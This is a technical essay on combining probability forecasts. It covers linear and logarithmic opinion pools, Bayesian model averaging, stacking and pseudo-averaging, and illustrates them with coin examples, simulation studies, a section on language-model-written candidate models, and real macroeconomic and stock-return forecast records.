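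Combining experts' opinions is difficult in practice because the joint probability of those opinions has to describe how much information the experts share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016) give a simple example in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. Someone draws a coin at random from a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see one toss land heads, and each says that the chance the coin is two-headed is 2/3. The right combined answer is 2/3 if they watched the same toss and 4/5 if they watched different tosses, even though their forecasts are identical in both cases.

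The range of possible answers is much wider than that. In each of the following cases the starting probability is 50 per cent, both advisers now correctly say 80 per cent, and only the structure of their information differs:

| What the advisers know | Correct combined probability |
|---|---|
| Both heard the same report | 80% |
| Each heard an independent report | 94% |
| The event is that two random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to more than 1, and each adviser has seen one number, a 0.8 | 100% |
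| A light is on if exactly one of two switches is up, and each adviser has seen one switch, which is up | 0% |

(In the last case, both switches are up with probability 1/16, only the left one with probability 1/4, only the right one with probability 1/4, and neither with probability 7/16.) The third case comes from a result in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions* (Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, 1995). If two experts' probabilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the only coherent way to combine them is to be certain of the event when they add up to more than 1. In the printed discussion, Robert Winkler wondered whether such results were pathological, and Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera replied that they were perhaps a little artificial. That seems fair, but the results do show that the experts' stated probabilities alone can't determine the combined probability.

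*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes the Bayesian approach as natural but hard to apply and, in full generality, computationally intractable. Satopää and his co-authors make it manageable by assuming that evidence consists of many small pieces, that each forecaster sees some of them, and that the pieces follow a normal distribution. Their model uses the overlap in forecasters' information to determine how far to push an average towards 0 or 1, an adjustment called extremizing. Forecasting teams had been making this adjustment by trial and error.

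In his comment on the 1995 paper, Dennis Lindley proposed avoiding the modelling by telling the second expert what the first one said, then adopting the second expert's answer. Dawid and Mortera replied that this only passes the problem to the second expert, who still needs a way to combine the opinions. But the second expert may know where the first one's information came from, and can often ask.

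### What an average cannot do

Dawid and colleagues define an expert, relative to a decision maker, as someone who started with the same probabilities for everything relevant and now knows at least as much. A decision maker who hears only the expert's probability should adopt it. Suppose the decision maker instead hears from several such experts and averages their probabilities, using positive weights that sum to one and don't depend on what the experts say. The average can equal the Bayesian response only if the experts always agree.

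The proof is short. Let $q_i$ be expert i's probability, $a_i$ the weight on it, and $c = \sum_i a_i q_i$ the average. If c is the Bayesian response, then its expected value, given what expert i said, has to be $q_i$, because that is what the decision maker would believe after hearing only expert i. It follows that $E(c\, q_i) = E(q_i^2)$. Multiplying by $a_i$ and adding over the experts gives $E(c^2) = \sum_i a_i E(q_i^2)$. Therefore

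$$\sum_i a_i E\big[(q_i - c)^2\big] = \sum_i a_i E(q_i^2) - 2 \sum_i a_i E(c\, q_i) + E(c^2) = 0 .$$

Squares can't be negative, so every $q_i$ must equal c. If the average also includes the decision maker's starting probability with a positive weight, the same proof shows that the experts' probabilities must always equal that starting probability.

Dawid and colleagues proved the result for two experts in a different way and conjectured that it holds for more. Richard Bradley offered a proof in 2018, but Dawid and Mortera (2020), in *Resolving some contradictions in the theory of linear opinion pools*, found a mathematical error that invalidated his main result. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, point out that the impossibility for positive weights still holds.

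The result requires positive weights. Suppose Gina and Ivan each toss the same coin ten times, both start from the uniform prior, and both get seven heads. Each gives the next toss a 0.667 chance of heads. Someone who saw all twenty tosses would give it 15/22, or 0.682. A linear formula that Dawid and colleagues credit to Mark Schervish gives the same answer, with a weight of 12/22 on Gina's forecast, 12/22 on Ivan's and −2/22 on the starting probability of 0.5. The negative weight corrects for counting the prior twice, since both forecasts already include it.

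In this example the plain average, 0.667, is wrong by only 0.015. Twenty tosses make Gina and Ivan surer about the coin, but the next toss would be uncertain even to someone who knew its exact chance of heads. The merger is different because enough evidence could make its outcome almost certain. Averaging therefore causes the largest errors when the forecasters hold separate evidence that bears directly on the event. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows that an average with fixed positive weights on different forecasts is under-confident. When both advisers say 80 per cent on independent evidence, their average is 80 per cent, but the event happens 94 per cent of the time.

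The definition of an expert can also be disputed. Roger Cooke, who worked with expert probabilities daily, wrote in the discussion that he could not recall a real situation where everybody plausibly had the same prior. Genest and Schervish noted that people usually know something about themselves that their doctor doesn't. A decision maker who would move only partway towards any single forecaster's probability can average the forecasts with positive weights without contradiction.

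### Why Bayesian model averaging escapes

The theorem is not an objection to combining models by Bayesian model averaging, because it applies only when people would adopt a forecaster's probability on learning it. In Bayesian model averaging, the hypotheses are that model A, B or C generated the data, and everyone has seen the same data. Someone who learns that model B gives heads a probability of 0.7 therefore learns nothing new about the coin and has no reason to adopt 0.7.

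The theorem also assumes fixed weights, whereas Bayes weights change with the data. Bayes weights therefore avoid Norman Dalkey's old objection to averaging, that the result usually depends on whether you average or update first. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) notes that the objection holds "at least if you use the same weights before and after".

### Two defences of averaging

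Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, works backwards from the average to the beliefs that would justify it. Raquel gives a proposition S a probability r, and her peer Quassim gives it q. If she moves to $wq + (1 - w)r$, she is behaving as if she had updated on his opinion by Bayes' theorem, with

$$\frac{p(q \mid S)}{p(q)} = 1 - w + \frac{w}{r}\, q .$$

Before hearing him, she must also expect his opinion to be r on average. Otherwise she should already have changed her own.

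Romeijn shows that, under some modelling assumptions, the weight w is Quassim's truth-conduciveness, a term from the theory of jury voting for the probability that he would vote for S if S were true, minus the probability that he would vote for it if S were false. For example, suppose Quassim answers only yes or no, and says yes with probability 0.8 if S is true and 0.3 if it is false. Then w should be 0.5. Suppose also that Raquel starts at 0.6. If he says yes, Bayes' theorem gives (0.6 × 0.8)/(0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.8, and the equally weighted average of 1 and 0.6 is also 0.8. If he says no, both methods give 0.3. Raquel could therefore estimate w from his record.

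The interpretation works best for one peer. Raquel can average in a second peer's opinion afterwards, but the overlap problem then returns. Romeijn concedes that the implied probabilities depend on whom she hears first and build in particular assumptions about how the peers' opinions are related.

Bayesian predictive synthesis, which Mike West and co-workers developed, is more general. Johnson and West (2018), in *Bayesian Predictive Synthesis*, start with a decision maker who receives a probability distribution $h_j$ from each forecaster for some quantity y, such as tomorrow's exchange rate. The decision maker states what they would believe if each forecaster named a single value $x_j$ instead. This is the synthesis function, $\alpha(y \mid x_1, \dots, x_J)$. They then average it over the values that the forecasters consider possible:

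$$p(y \mid h_1, \dots, h_J) = \int \alpha(y \mid x_1, \dots, x_J) \prod_j h_j(x_j)\, dx_1 \cdots dx_J .$$

If the decision maker thinks y will equal forecaster j's value with a fixed probability $q_j$, the synthesis function gives a linear pool with weights $q_j$. Other synthesis functions can correct a forecaster's bias, or give less weight to forecasters who agree only because they copy one another. In a test on the price of the euro in late 2016, the weights from Bayesian model averaging converged on a single model and the weights from synthesis did not, though the two methods forecast about equally well.

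This justifies a linear pool for anyone who holds the beliefs that the synthesis function expresses, though Johnson and West say that no function is correct for everyone. It does not solve the merger problem, which requires multiplying the evidence behind the forecasters' opinions. The formula instead averages over what the forecasters think might happen. If the values $x_j$ can only be yes or no, and the synthesis function treats yes and no alike, two forecasts of 80 per cent can never combine to more than 80 per cent.

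### Arguments for multiplying

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, argue for multiplication without assuming a common prior. You are 40 per cent confident that candidate X will win an election, and an equally competent columnist says 80. Their rule, which they call upco, multiplies the two probabilities and rescales:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = 0.73 .$$

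You then use Jeffrey conditionalization to adjust your other beliefs to fit. Next you read another column, which gives candidate Z a 60 per cent chance in a different race, and do the same. It shouldn't matter which column you read first.

Suppose you start with probabilities of 0.3 that both candidates win, 0.1 that only X does, 0.2 that only Z does and 0.4 that neither does. With upco you finish at 0.759 for X and 0.724 for Z, whichever you read about first. If you split the difference each time, you finish at 0.603 for X and 0.592 for Z when you read about X first, and at 0.610 for X and 0.627 for Z when you read about Z first.

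Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, among rules that meet four conditions, upco is the only one that always avoids this. Swapping the two opinions must not change the result. The result must not jump when an opinion changes slightly. If one person's probability is 50 per cent, the result must rise when the other's probability rises. Two opinions of 50 per cent must combine to 50 per cent.

The last condition is the most questionable. Suppose a disease affects 10 per cent of patients, and two doctors with independent tests each now say 50 per cent. Each test has raised the odds from 1/9 to 1, a Bayes factor of 9, so together they raise the odds to 9, a probability of 90 per cent. Upco gives 50 per cent. It is the product rule with a starting probability of one half, so it suits questions on which people without evidence would say 50 per cent. Pettigrew and Weisberg treat a forecast of 50 per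 cent as having no opinion, and they say that their conditions won't suit every case.

Baccelli and Stewart defend a different kind of multiplication, the logarithmic pool (which they call geometric), for people who share a prior and announce their full distributions. Suppose someone rolls a fair die. One person learns that the number is even, and another learns that it is more than 3. The first gives 1/3 each to 2, 4 and 6, and the second gives 1/3 each to 4, 5 and 6. The logarithmic pool keeps only the numbers that both consider possible and gives 1/2 each to 4 and 6, which is correct. The linear pool still gives 2 and 5 a total of 1/3. Carvalho and colleagues saw it as a weakness that one person can rule out a value for everybody, but here each person knows that the numbers they rule out are impossible. The method needs the full distributions. If the two people announce only the probability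 of a 6, both say 1/3, and the pool gives 1/3 instead of 1/2.

### A test for which picture fits

If forecasters would still disagree after telling one another everything they know, they differ in how they think the world works, and it makes sense to treat them as rival models. In the discussion of the 1995 paper, Simon French gave the example of a Keynesian and a monetarist economist. Their forecasts would differ even if they had the same figures, and their records on the same questions can supply Bayes weights. If the forecasters would agree after sharing what they know, as the two advisers would, they differ only in information. The organizer should then get them to share it, or else model how much of it overlaps.

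Past forecasts can help when the thought experiment is inconclusive. People who share a prior and differ only in information should rarely disagree widely. Burdzy and Pitman (2019), in *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions*, study how often they can, and a rough limit is easy to find. Whenever one person gives an event at least 90 per cent and the other at most 10, one of them has given the actual outcome a probability of at most 10 per cent. Each should do this on at most a tenth of the questions, so such disagreements can occur on at most a fifth. A higher rate over a long record means that the forecasters differ in more than their information.

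Three or more forecasters may be unable to share a prior even if every pair of them could. Suppose one forecaster has narrowed the possibilities to X and Y and thinks X three times as probable, another has narrowed them to Y and Z and thinks Y twice as probable, and a third has narrowed them to X and Z and thinks X five times as probable. Any two of them could share a prior, but all three cannot, because the first two ratios imply that X is six times as probable as Z. Bayes factors of 3, 2 and 5 would be inconsistent for the same reason. *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors* (2025) gives the exact conditions under which agreement in pairs guarantees a common prior.

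The most direct evidence of how much the forecasters' information overlaps is what happened when they agreed. If both advisers moved from 50 per cent to 80 on many occasions and the event happened about 80 per cent of the time, they were mostly repeating the same information, and averaging was right. If it happened about 94 per cent of the time, their evidence was independent. Bayes factors can choose between these two models. If the evidence really is independent, the Bayes factor for that model will typically be about 25 after forty such occasions. Until the record is that long, an organizer who gives each model a weight of one half would put the next merger at 87 per cent when both advisers again say 80.

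## Simulation experiments on Bayes weights and their rivals

The argument for Bayes weights assumes that one of the candidate models is true, which nobody can check with real data. In a simulation, the experimenter generates the data from a known process and can see how the weights change when that process is included among the candidates or left out.

A coin shows the mechanism. The list has two models, one with a 0.4 chance of heads and one with a 0.6 chance, and they start equal. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails there are. Suppose that 100 tosses give exactly as many heads as the true chance implies:

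| True chance of heads | Heads in 100 tosses | Odds on 0.6 against 0.4 | Bayes forecast | Forecast of the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60 | 3,325 to 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.55 | 55 | 58 to 1 | 0.597 | 0.550 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In the first row the set is closed, and nearly all the weight goes to the true model. In the second row the set is open, and nearly all the weight again goes to 0.6 because it is closer to the truth than 0.4, although a mixture with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would give the true probability of 0.55. More data push the weights further from that mixture. After 550 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds on 0.6 are about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1.

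Any two models behave this way, as do two forecasters over a long record. If one has a better log score by an average of Δ per observation, the Bayes factor in its favor after n observations is roughly $e^{n\Delta}$. Even a Δ of 0.01, the difference between assigning probability 0.606 and 0.600 to what happens, leads to odds of 22,000 to 1 after 1,000 observations.

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)*, distinguish two kinds of open set, in which the true model is not on the list. In the first, the analyst has a model she believes but leaves it out because it is too unwieldy to compute with or explain. In the second, nobody can write the true process down. In both cases, Bayesian model averaging ends up using the one listed model closest to the truth in expected log score. The ln K bound still holds, but it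 guarantees only that the average keeps up with the best single model.

Even in a closed set, Bayes factors need suitable priors to find the true model. Moreno, Serrano-Pérez and Torres-Ruiz (2025), in *Consistency of Bayes factors for linear models*, prove this for linear regressions by comparing a model with p predictors to an empty model with none. When p is fixed, several common default priors lead to the true model as the sample grows, but a prior that Cui and George proposed in 2008 never settles on the empty model when that model is true. When p grows in proportion to the sample, every prior they study fails for some true models. The prior that carries about as much information as a single observation ends up favouring the empty model whichever model is true.

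### Two models that are equally wrong

The last row of the coin table shows exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses, which a fair coin gives only 8 per cent of the time. With 56 heads, the odds on the 0.6 model are 130 to 1, which gives it a weight of 0.992. For a fair coin, one of the two wrong models gets a weight above 0.99 in 27 per cent of runs of 100 tosses, 91 per cent of runs of 10,000 and 99 per cent of runs of a million. The 0.4 and 0.6 models are equally likely to be the one favoured.

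The weight of 0.992 would be exactly right in a closed set. If someone picked the coin at random from a bag with equal numbers of 0.4 and 0.6 coins, 130 of every 131 coins that gave 56 heads would be 0.6 coins. The calculation is the same for the fair coin, but the assumption that the coin is one of these two types is false.

Biologists ran into this when they compared evolutionary trees. *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution*, an overview of a journal issue on the subject, describes a seeming paradox in which large amounts of data lead to growing confidence in a wrong tree. This happens when several trees are nearly equally right or wrong, and confidence then grows faster than accuracy.

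Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, cite earlier work showing that the log Bayes factor between equally wrong models behaves like a random walk in large samples, as it does for the coin. They then calculate how much it varies from one data set to the next in linear regression. Suppose both models assume errors with variance σ², while the true variance is σ*². Write $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$ for the predictions each model would make at its best, and d for the number of degrees of freedom (roughly, fitted coefficients) that the models do not share. The variance is

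$$\operatorname{Var}(\log B_{12}) = \frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2} \times \frac{\lVert \hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_2 \rVert^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{d}{2} \left( \frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2} \right)^2 .$$

In an example with 100 observations, two models have one unrelated predictor each, and their best predictions typically differ by half a standard deviation of the errors. If the models assume the correct error size, the log Bayes factor has a variance of 25 + 1 = 26 and a standard deviation of about 5, so a change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by about 160. If the true errors are twice as large as the models assume, the variance is 116, and a change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by nearly 50,000.

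The formula includes the distance between the two models but not their distance from the truth. Models that differ by a predictor or two share most of their coefficients, so this problem affects them less. The worst case is a short list of very different models, which statisticians often recommend to cover the possibilities.

Oelrich and colleagues also resampled real data. They first used data from a study by Smets and Wouters, whose model of the economy is a starting point for much of the work at central banks. The study compared a base model with eight restricted versions. One version got a weight of 0.99 and the base model got 0.01, but Smets and Wouters carried on with the base model. In 1,000 resampled versions of the data, one model had a weight above 0.99 in 35 per cent of cases, and five different models did so at least once. The second data set was brain scans of 25 people listening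 to speech. The published analysis gave probability 1.00 to the claim that sound enters the network through one particular region, but a noticeable share of the resamples gave conclusive evidence for a different region.

If the set of models is closed, meaning that one of them generated the data, a Bayesian could reasonably object that the weights are conditional on the data that arrived, so data that might have arrived are irrelevant. But surely nobody believes that one of nine simplified models generated the economy's statistics, and without that belief it is hard to say what the 0.99 is the probability of.

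Egidi and Ntzoufras, in *Stochastic Bayes factors*, simulate many new data sets from each fitted model and compute the Bayes factor for each one. A model passes their check if the observed Bayes factor is not unusual among those from its own simulated data, and if nearly all of those favour the same model. They tried this on simulated regressions with 100 observations. When the true model was one of the pair, it generally passed, though once it failed despite a log Bayes factor of 57 in its favour. When two models with different predictors were both wrong, the check could not separate them, which is the warning an analyst would want. But when the truth was a fifth-degree polynomial and the candidates were a straight line and a cubic, the cubic met both conditions, so the check gave no warning.

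### Stacking and pseudo-averaging

The main rivals to Bayes weights start from leave-one-out cross-validation. The analyst fits a model to all the data except one observation, notes the probability it gives to the missing one, and repeats this for every observation. Write $p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k)$ for the probability that model k gives to observation i after learning from the rest. Pseudo-averaging (often called pseudo-BMA) multiplies these probabilities for each model and uses the products in place of marginal likelihoods:

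$$w_k = \frac{\prod_i p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k)}{\sum_j \prod_i p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_j)} .$$

Stacking chooses the weights, none negative and summing to one, that give the mixture the best average score:

$$\max_w \; \frac1n \sum_i \log \sum_k w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k) .$$

Refitting every model n times would be slow, so Yao and colleagues fit each model once by simulation, then reweight the simulated parameter values to approximate the fit without observation i. Values that give that observation a high probability get less weight, and a smoothing step keeps a few very large weights from dominating.

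For the ten tosses with seven heads, the three methods give:

| Model | Leave-one-out product | Bayes weight | Pseudo-averaging | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chance of heads 0.5) | 0.000977 | 0.247 | 0.241 | 0 |
| B (chance of heads 0.7) | 0.002224 | 0.562 | 0.548 | 1 |
| C (chance unknown) | 0.000857 | 0.191 | 0.211 | 0 |

Models A and B have no parameters to estimate, so their cross-validation products equal their marginal likelihoods. Model C scores a little better than before, because cross-validation scores its predictions only after it has been fitted to nine tosses. Stacking gives all the weight to B, since 0.7 is exactly the proportion of heads and no mixture can fit these tosses better. Stacking doesn't favor spreading the weights, although people tend to describe it that way. Yao and colleagues warn that its weights can be unstable when there are few observations for each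 parameter.

Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, explains why weights of the first two kinds pile up on one model as data accumulate. With prior weights $a_k$, the Bayes weights are the ones that minimize

$$\sum_k w_k \log \frac{w_k}{a_k} - \sum_k w_k \log p(D \mid M_k) .$$

The first sum is a penalty for moving away from the prior weights, and it does not grow with the data. The second is an average of the models' log scores, which can't be higher than the best model's score. With enough data, the minimum therefore puts all the weight on the best model. The same is true of pseudo-averaging and any other rule that exponentiates a total score. Stacking takes the logarithm after mixing, so a mixture can score higher than any of its members.

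Yao and colleagues also propose a bootstrapped version of pseudo-averaging. It repeatedly gives the observations random weights to allow for differences between this data set and the next. This reweighting keeps the model weights away from 0 and 1.

All these methods can only average the models' predictions. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, points out that no weighted average can reproduce a true distribution that arises in some other way, such as from a sum. If the outcome is the sum of two dice and each model describes one die, every mixture gives zero probability to a total of twelve.

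### Simulated regressions

Yao and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated mixture of normal distributions, simulated regressions and two real data sets. In open sets, bootstrapped pseudo-averaging did better than both Bayes weights and plain pseudo-averaging, and stacking did better still. They recommend stacking, with bootstrapped pseudo-averaging as an approximation when computing time is short.

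In Vassend's experiments, the ranking of the methods depended on sample size. The simulated outcome depended on 20 predictors, or 10 in some runs, while each of the ten candidate models used one to five predictors chosen at random, so the set was always open. He repeated the simulation a thousand times with samples of 10 to 200 observations, comparing stacking, pseudo-averaging with the data split into five parts, and a method of his own. Stacking beat pseudo-averaging in the largest samples but did substantially worse in the smallest, because it had to estimate the best mixture from very little data.

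His own method is a compromise that first estimates each model's optimism, which is how much its log score on the data it was fitted to exceeds its score on new data. Models with less optimism get higher starting weights. The method then chooses the weights that maximize the mixture's log score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. The penalty dominates when there is little data, and the mixture's score dominates when there is a lot, as in stacking. In the simulations, the method matched the better of its two rivals in both cases, and its weights varied less from run to run.

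Vassend also combined six machine-learning models on twelve real data sets, such as medical records and credit decisions. His method had the best log loss on nine of them, averaging 0.337 against 0.341 for stacking and 0.344 for pseudo-averaging. He writes that pseudo-averaging beat every form of stacking on the four smallest data sets, but his table shows this only for the two with fewer than 100 rows. The experiments do not include ordinary Bayes weights.

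Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026), in *To select or not to select*, do include them, in a simulated closed set. The outcome depends on one predictor, with an effect between 0.01 and 1 and errors of standard deviation 1. The smaller model omits the predictor and the larger one includes it. Riha and colleagues drew samples of 20 and of 100 observations, 500 times each, and compared five strategies:

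- always using the larger model
- using the larger model only if its Bayes factor is above 6
- using whichever model has the better leave-one-out score
- averaging with Bayes weights
- stacking

They scored each by its log score on new data, scaled up to the size of the sample, and treated a gap of 4 or less as too small to matter. Most gaps were smaller than that. When the effect was tiny, the smaller model predicted best although it was false, because estimating a tiny effect adds more error than ignoring it. In a narrow range of effects, Bayes averaging slightly beat both models. Over a range of somewhat larger effects, every way of selecting or averaging did worse than using the larger model alone, and the Bayes factor rule did worst. Demanding a Bayes factor of 6 amounts to starting with a probability of 6/7, or 86 per cent, that there is no effect, which is a strong assumption that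 users of the rule may not intend. Results were similar when the errors came from a slightly heavier-tailed distribution, so that neither model was quite true.

### Models written by a language model

Lists of models used to be short because someone had to write each one. Large Language Bayes, a method Justin Domke introduced in 2025, uses a language model to turn a description of the problem into many candidate models, written as programs. It then fits each one and averages the results with Bayes weights. There is no reason to think any of the programs is true, so the set is open from the start.

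Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, replace the Bayes weights with a form of stacking. They use real data on expected annual losses from natural hazards in American counties. A language model wrote 250 programs for each of three hazards. The researchers kept the programs that ran, fitted them to 20 counties, and tested the combinations on 10 others.

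| Hazard | Largest Bayes weight | Stacking weights | Held-out score, Bayes | Held-out score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238, 0.003 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

With data from twenty counties, one program already received essentially all the Bayes weight in every task. Bhide and colleagues' version of stacking penalizes moving away from the Bayes weights, yet for hurricanes it gave almost no weight to the program that Bayes had chosen. The two methods predicted the held-out counties equally well. Bhide and colleagues interpret this as stacking representing uncertainty better without losing accuracy. They may be right, but they tested only accuracy, where stacking gained nothing, and ten counties per task were too few to reveal a small difference.

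In the flood results, mixing two programs gave the same score, to three decimals, as using one of them alone, which would be a strange coincidence unless the programs make nearly identical predictions. Bhide and colleagues removed programs with identical code, but this would not catch the same model written in two ways. The score is also very poor. If −370 is the total for ten counties, the combined forecast gave a typical loss a density of about e⁻³⁷, and no choice of weights can do much to improve forecasts from such programs.

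### Choosing how the models are wrong

A simulation cannot show how often real lists of candidates are wrong in the way the experimenter chose. In the coin example, mixing helped because the true chance, 0.55, lay between the two candidates. If it had been 0.65, stacking and Bayes weights would both have ended up putting all the weight on 0.6, and neither would have been better. Vassend's candidates each hold a random part of the truth, which is when mixtures do well. In the two-model example of Riha and colleagues, one candidate is true or nearly true, so a mixture can add little. Only records of real forecasts can show which case is more common.

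Many Bayesians have a different reply to the open-set experiments: a poor list of models calls for a better list. In a comment on the stacking paper, McAlinn, Aastveit and West wrote of the trouble with Bayesian model averaging that "This is not a failure of Bayesian thinking, of course". Andrew Gelman, one of Yao's co-authors, quotes them in his blog post *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)* (2018). Yao and colleagues partly agree. They write that one would ideally build a larger model that contains the candidates as special cases. They offer stacking because building one takes a lot of work, and because people often have only the separate models they have already fitted.

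For the coin, the list of models is easy to improve by adding model C, which leaves the chance of heads unknown, to the models with 0.4 and 0.6. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, C has a weight of only 0.17 and the forecast is 0.589. After 550 heads in 1,000, C has a weight of 0.87 and the forecast is 0.556. The better list therefore does bring the forecast close to the true chance of 0.55, but slowly. Stacking the original two models would have given 0.550 after the first hundred tosses, although this example favours stacking because the proportion of heads is exactly the true chance.

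Simulations by Riha and colleagues support the same reply in regression, but they also show that the choice of prior matters. Suppose a model has 30 uncorrelated predictors, and each effect has its own normal prior with standard deviation 1, the same as that of the errors. Together, these priors imply that the predictors explain about 30/31, or 97 per cent, of the variation in the outcome. In simulations with 100 observations and correlated predictors, models with such priors predicted worse as the number of predictors approached the true number, 30. With a prior on the total share of variation explained, predictions did not get worse, and there was no need to select a smaller model.

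They found much the same when none of the candidate models contained the true curve. With 50 observations, ordinary polynomials predicted worse as their degree rose, while two flexible methods that limit how much the curve can vary stayed stable. These experiments covered only models that add up separate effects, and only cases with at least as many observations as predictors.

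## How Bayes weights have done on real forecasts

Macroeconomics supplies the most direct test of Bayes weights on real outcomes. Amisano and Geweke (2012), in *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models*, combined three models of the American economy:

- a factor model, in which a few hidden forces move many series together
- an equilibrium model, built from economic theory about households, firms and the central bank
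- a vector autoregression, which predicts each series from the recent values of all of them

Every quarter from 1966 to 2011, they refitted each model to the data since 1951. They recorded the density it gave to the next quarter's values of seven series, including inflation, hours worked and consumption growth. For each of the 184 quarters, they combined the models' forecasts with Bayes weights, with equal weights, and with a fitted pool. The fitted pool uses the weights that would have given the best total log score up to that date, which amounts to stacking past forecasts.

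| Total log score (higher is better) | 1966–1984 | 1985–2007 | 2008–2011 | Whole record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model | −540.7 | −438.0 | −105.2 | −1083.9 |
| Equilibrium model | −559.7 | −436.6 | −100.8 | −1097.0 |
| Vector autoregression | −609.1 | −410.9 | −102.5 | −1122.4 |
| Bayes weights | −541.8 | −412.0 | −101.7 | −1085.0 |
| Fitted pool | −530.0 | −407.6 | −104.7 | −1043.4 |
| Equal weights | −526.1 | −411.4 | −99.3 | −1036.7 |

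In the columns for the shorter periods, the Bayes weights and the fitted pool restart from one third each. Equal weights beat Bayes weights by 48 over the whole record, giving each quarter's outcome a density about 30 per cent higher on average.

Bayes weights finished 1.1 behind the factor model, the best of the three. That is ln 3, the most the ln K guarantee allows for three candidates. By early 1972, after about six years of forecasts, the factor model had more than 99 per cent of the weight, and it kept it until 2011. (One sentence in the paper names the wrong models here, but its table of weights is clear.)

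A different model did best in each of the three periods. Between 1985 and 2007 the vector autoregression beat the factor model by 27, but the factor model had entered 1985 with a lead of 68, so the Bayes weights hardly changed. Restarting the weights at the beginning of each period would have given a total of −1055.4, which is 30 better than without restarting but still 19 worse than equal weights. Only someone who already knew the dates could have restarted them at the right times.

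Bayesian averaging improved forecasts much more within each model than across models. When Amisano and Geweke forecast with the single most probable set of parameter values instead of averaging over all of them, the total log score fell by 51 for the factor model, 31 for the equilibrium model and 143 for the vector autoregression, which has the most parameters. Averaging over parameters widened the forecasts, and all three models were too confident about extreme outcomes. Averaging over models with Bayes weights added almost nothing, because only one model was left in the average after 1972.

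Equal weights gained most in the quarters that every model forecast poorly. The density from an equal mixture of three models is always at least a third of the best model's density, so the mixture's log score can be at most 1.1 below that model's in any quarter, while a single model's can be lower by any amount. The models' forecasts differed most in the worst quarters. The factor model usually forecast best in those quarters, but the equilibrium model did in the last quarter of 2008.

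Geweke and Amisano had found a similar pattern in share prices in *Optimal Prediction Pools* (2009, journal version 2011). They scored six models of the daily return on the S&P 500 index over 7,324 days from 1976 to 2005. They did not compute Bayes weights, because they refitted the models to a rolling window of 1,250 days and some of the models used single best-fitting parameter values. But the best model, in which volatility changes from day to day and shocks have heavy tails, led the second by 19 in log score, so Bayes weights would almost certainly have settled on it.

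A pool with weights fitted only to past forecasts beat the best single model by 48 points of log score. One of the three models the pool relied on scored 232 points below the best. If that gap were a log Bayes factor, the odds against the model would be about 10¹⁰⁰ to one. Yet removing it would have lowered the pool's log score by 19 points, because it was wrong on different days from the others.

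The gain of 48 is spread over forty times as many forecasts as in the macroeconomic record, so the improvement per forecast is much smaller. The density given to a typical day's return rose by less than 1 per cent.

### Why a simple average is hard to beat

Clemen notes that Victor Zarnowitz commented in 1967 on how well the average of several forecasts of US output did. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, tested averaging against more elaborate rules. They used quarterly forecasts of growth in real and nominal gross national product from four well-known models, those of Wharton Econometrics, Chase Econometrics, Data Resources and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. The forecasts were for one to four quarters ahead, with 45 or 46 observations for each horizon from 1971 to 1982.

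The main alternative to the simple average was the set of weights that minimizes the variance of the combined error, estimated from the previous 20 forecasts. The simple average had a mean squared error 17.6 per cent lower. The fitted weights could be extreme, especially when Clemen and Winkler estimated them from only five forecasts. In one case the four models predicted growth of 8.5, 7.4, 3.3 and 7.6 per cent, and the weights were −2.36, 0.12, 3.36 and −0.11. The combined forecast was −9.0 per cent, while the simple average would have been 6.7 per cent and actual growth was 6.8 per cent.

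The trouble came from correlation. The models' errors had correlations between 0.82 and 0.96, because all four missed the same turns in the economy. Take two forecasters who are equally good, with errors of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If the first gets weight w, the variance of the combined error is

$$0.95 + 0.2 \left( w - \tfrac12 \right)^2 .$$

The best weight is one half, which lowers the error variance from 1 to 0.95. A weight estimated from 20 past errors has a standard error of about 0.49, so about three times in ten it gives one forecaster a negative weight. On average, the error in the estimated weight adds 0.05 to the variance, which cancels the gain from combining.

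Equal weights also lose little accuracy when the forecasters differ. If the second forecaster's errors are 10 per cent larger than the first's, the best weights are 0.96 and 0.04. Using equal weights instead raises the variance of the error by about 5 per cent, roughly as much as estimating the weights from 20 forecasts would.

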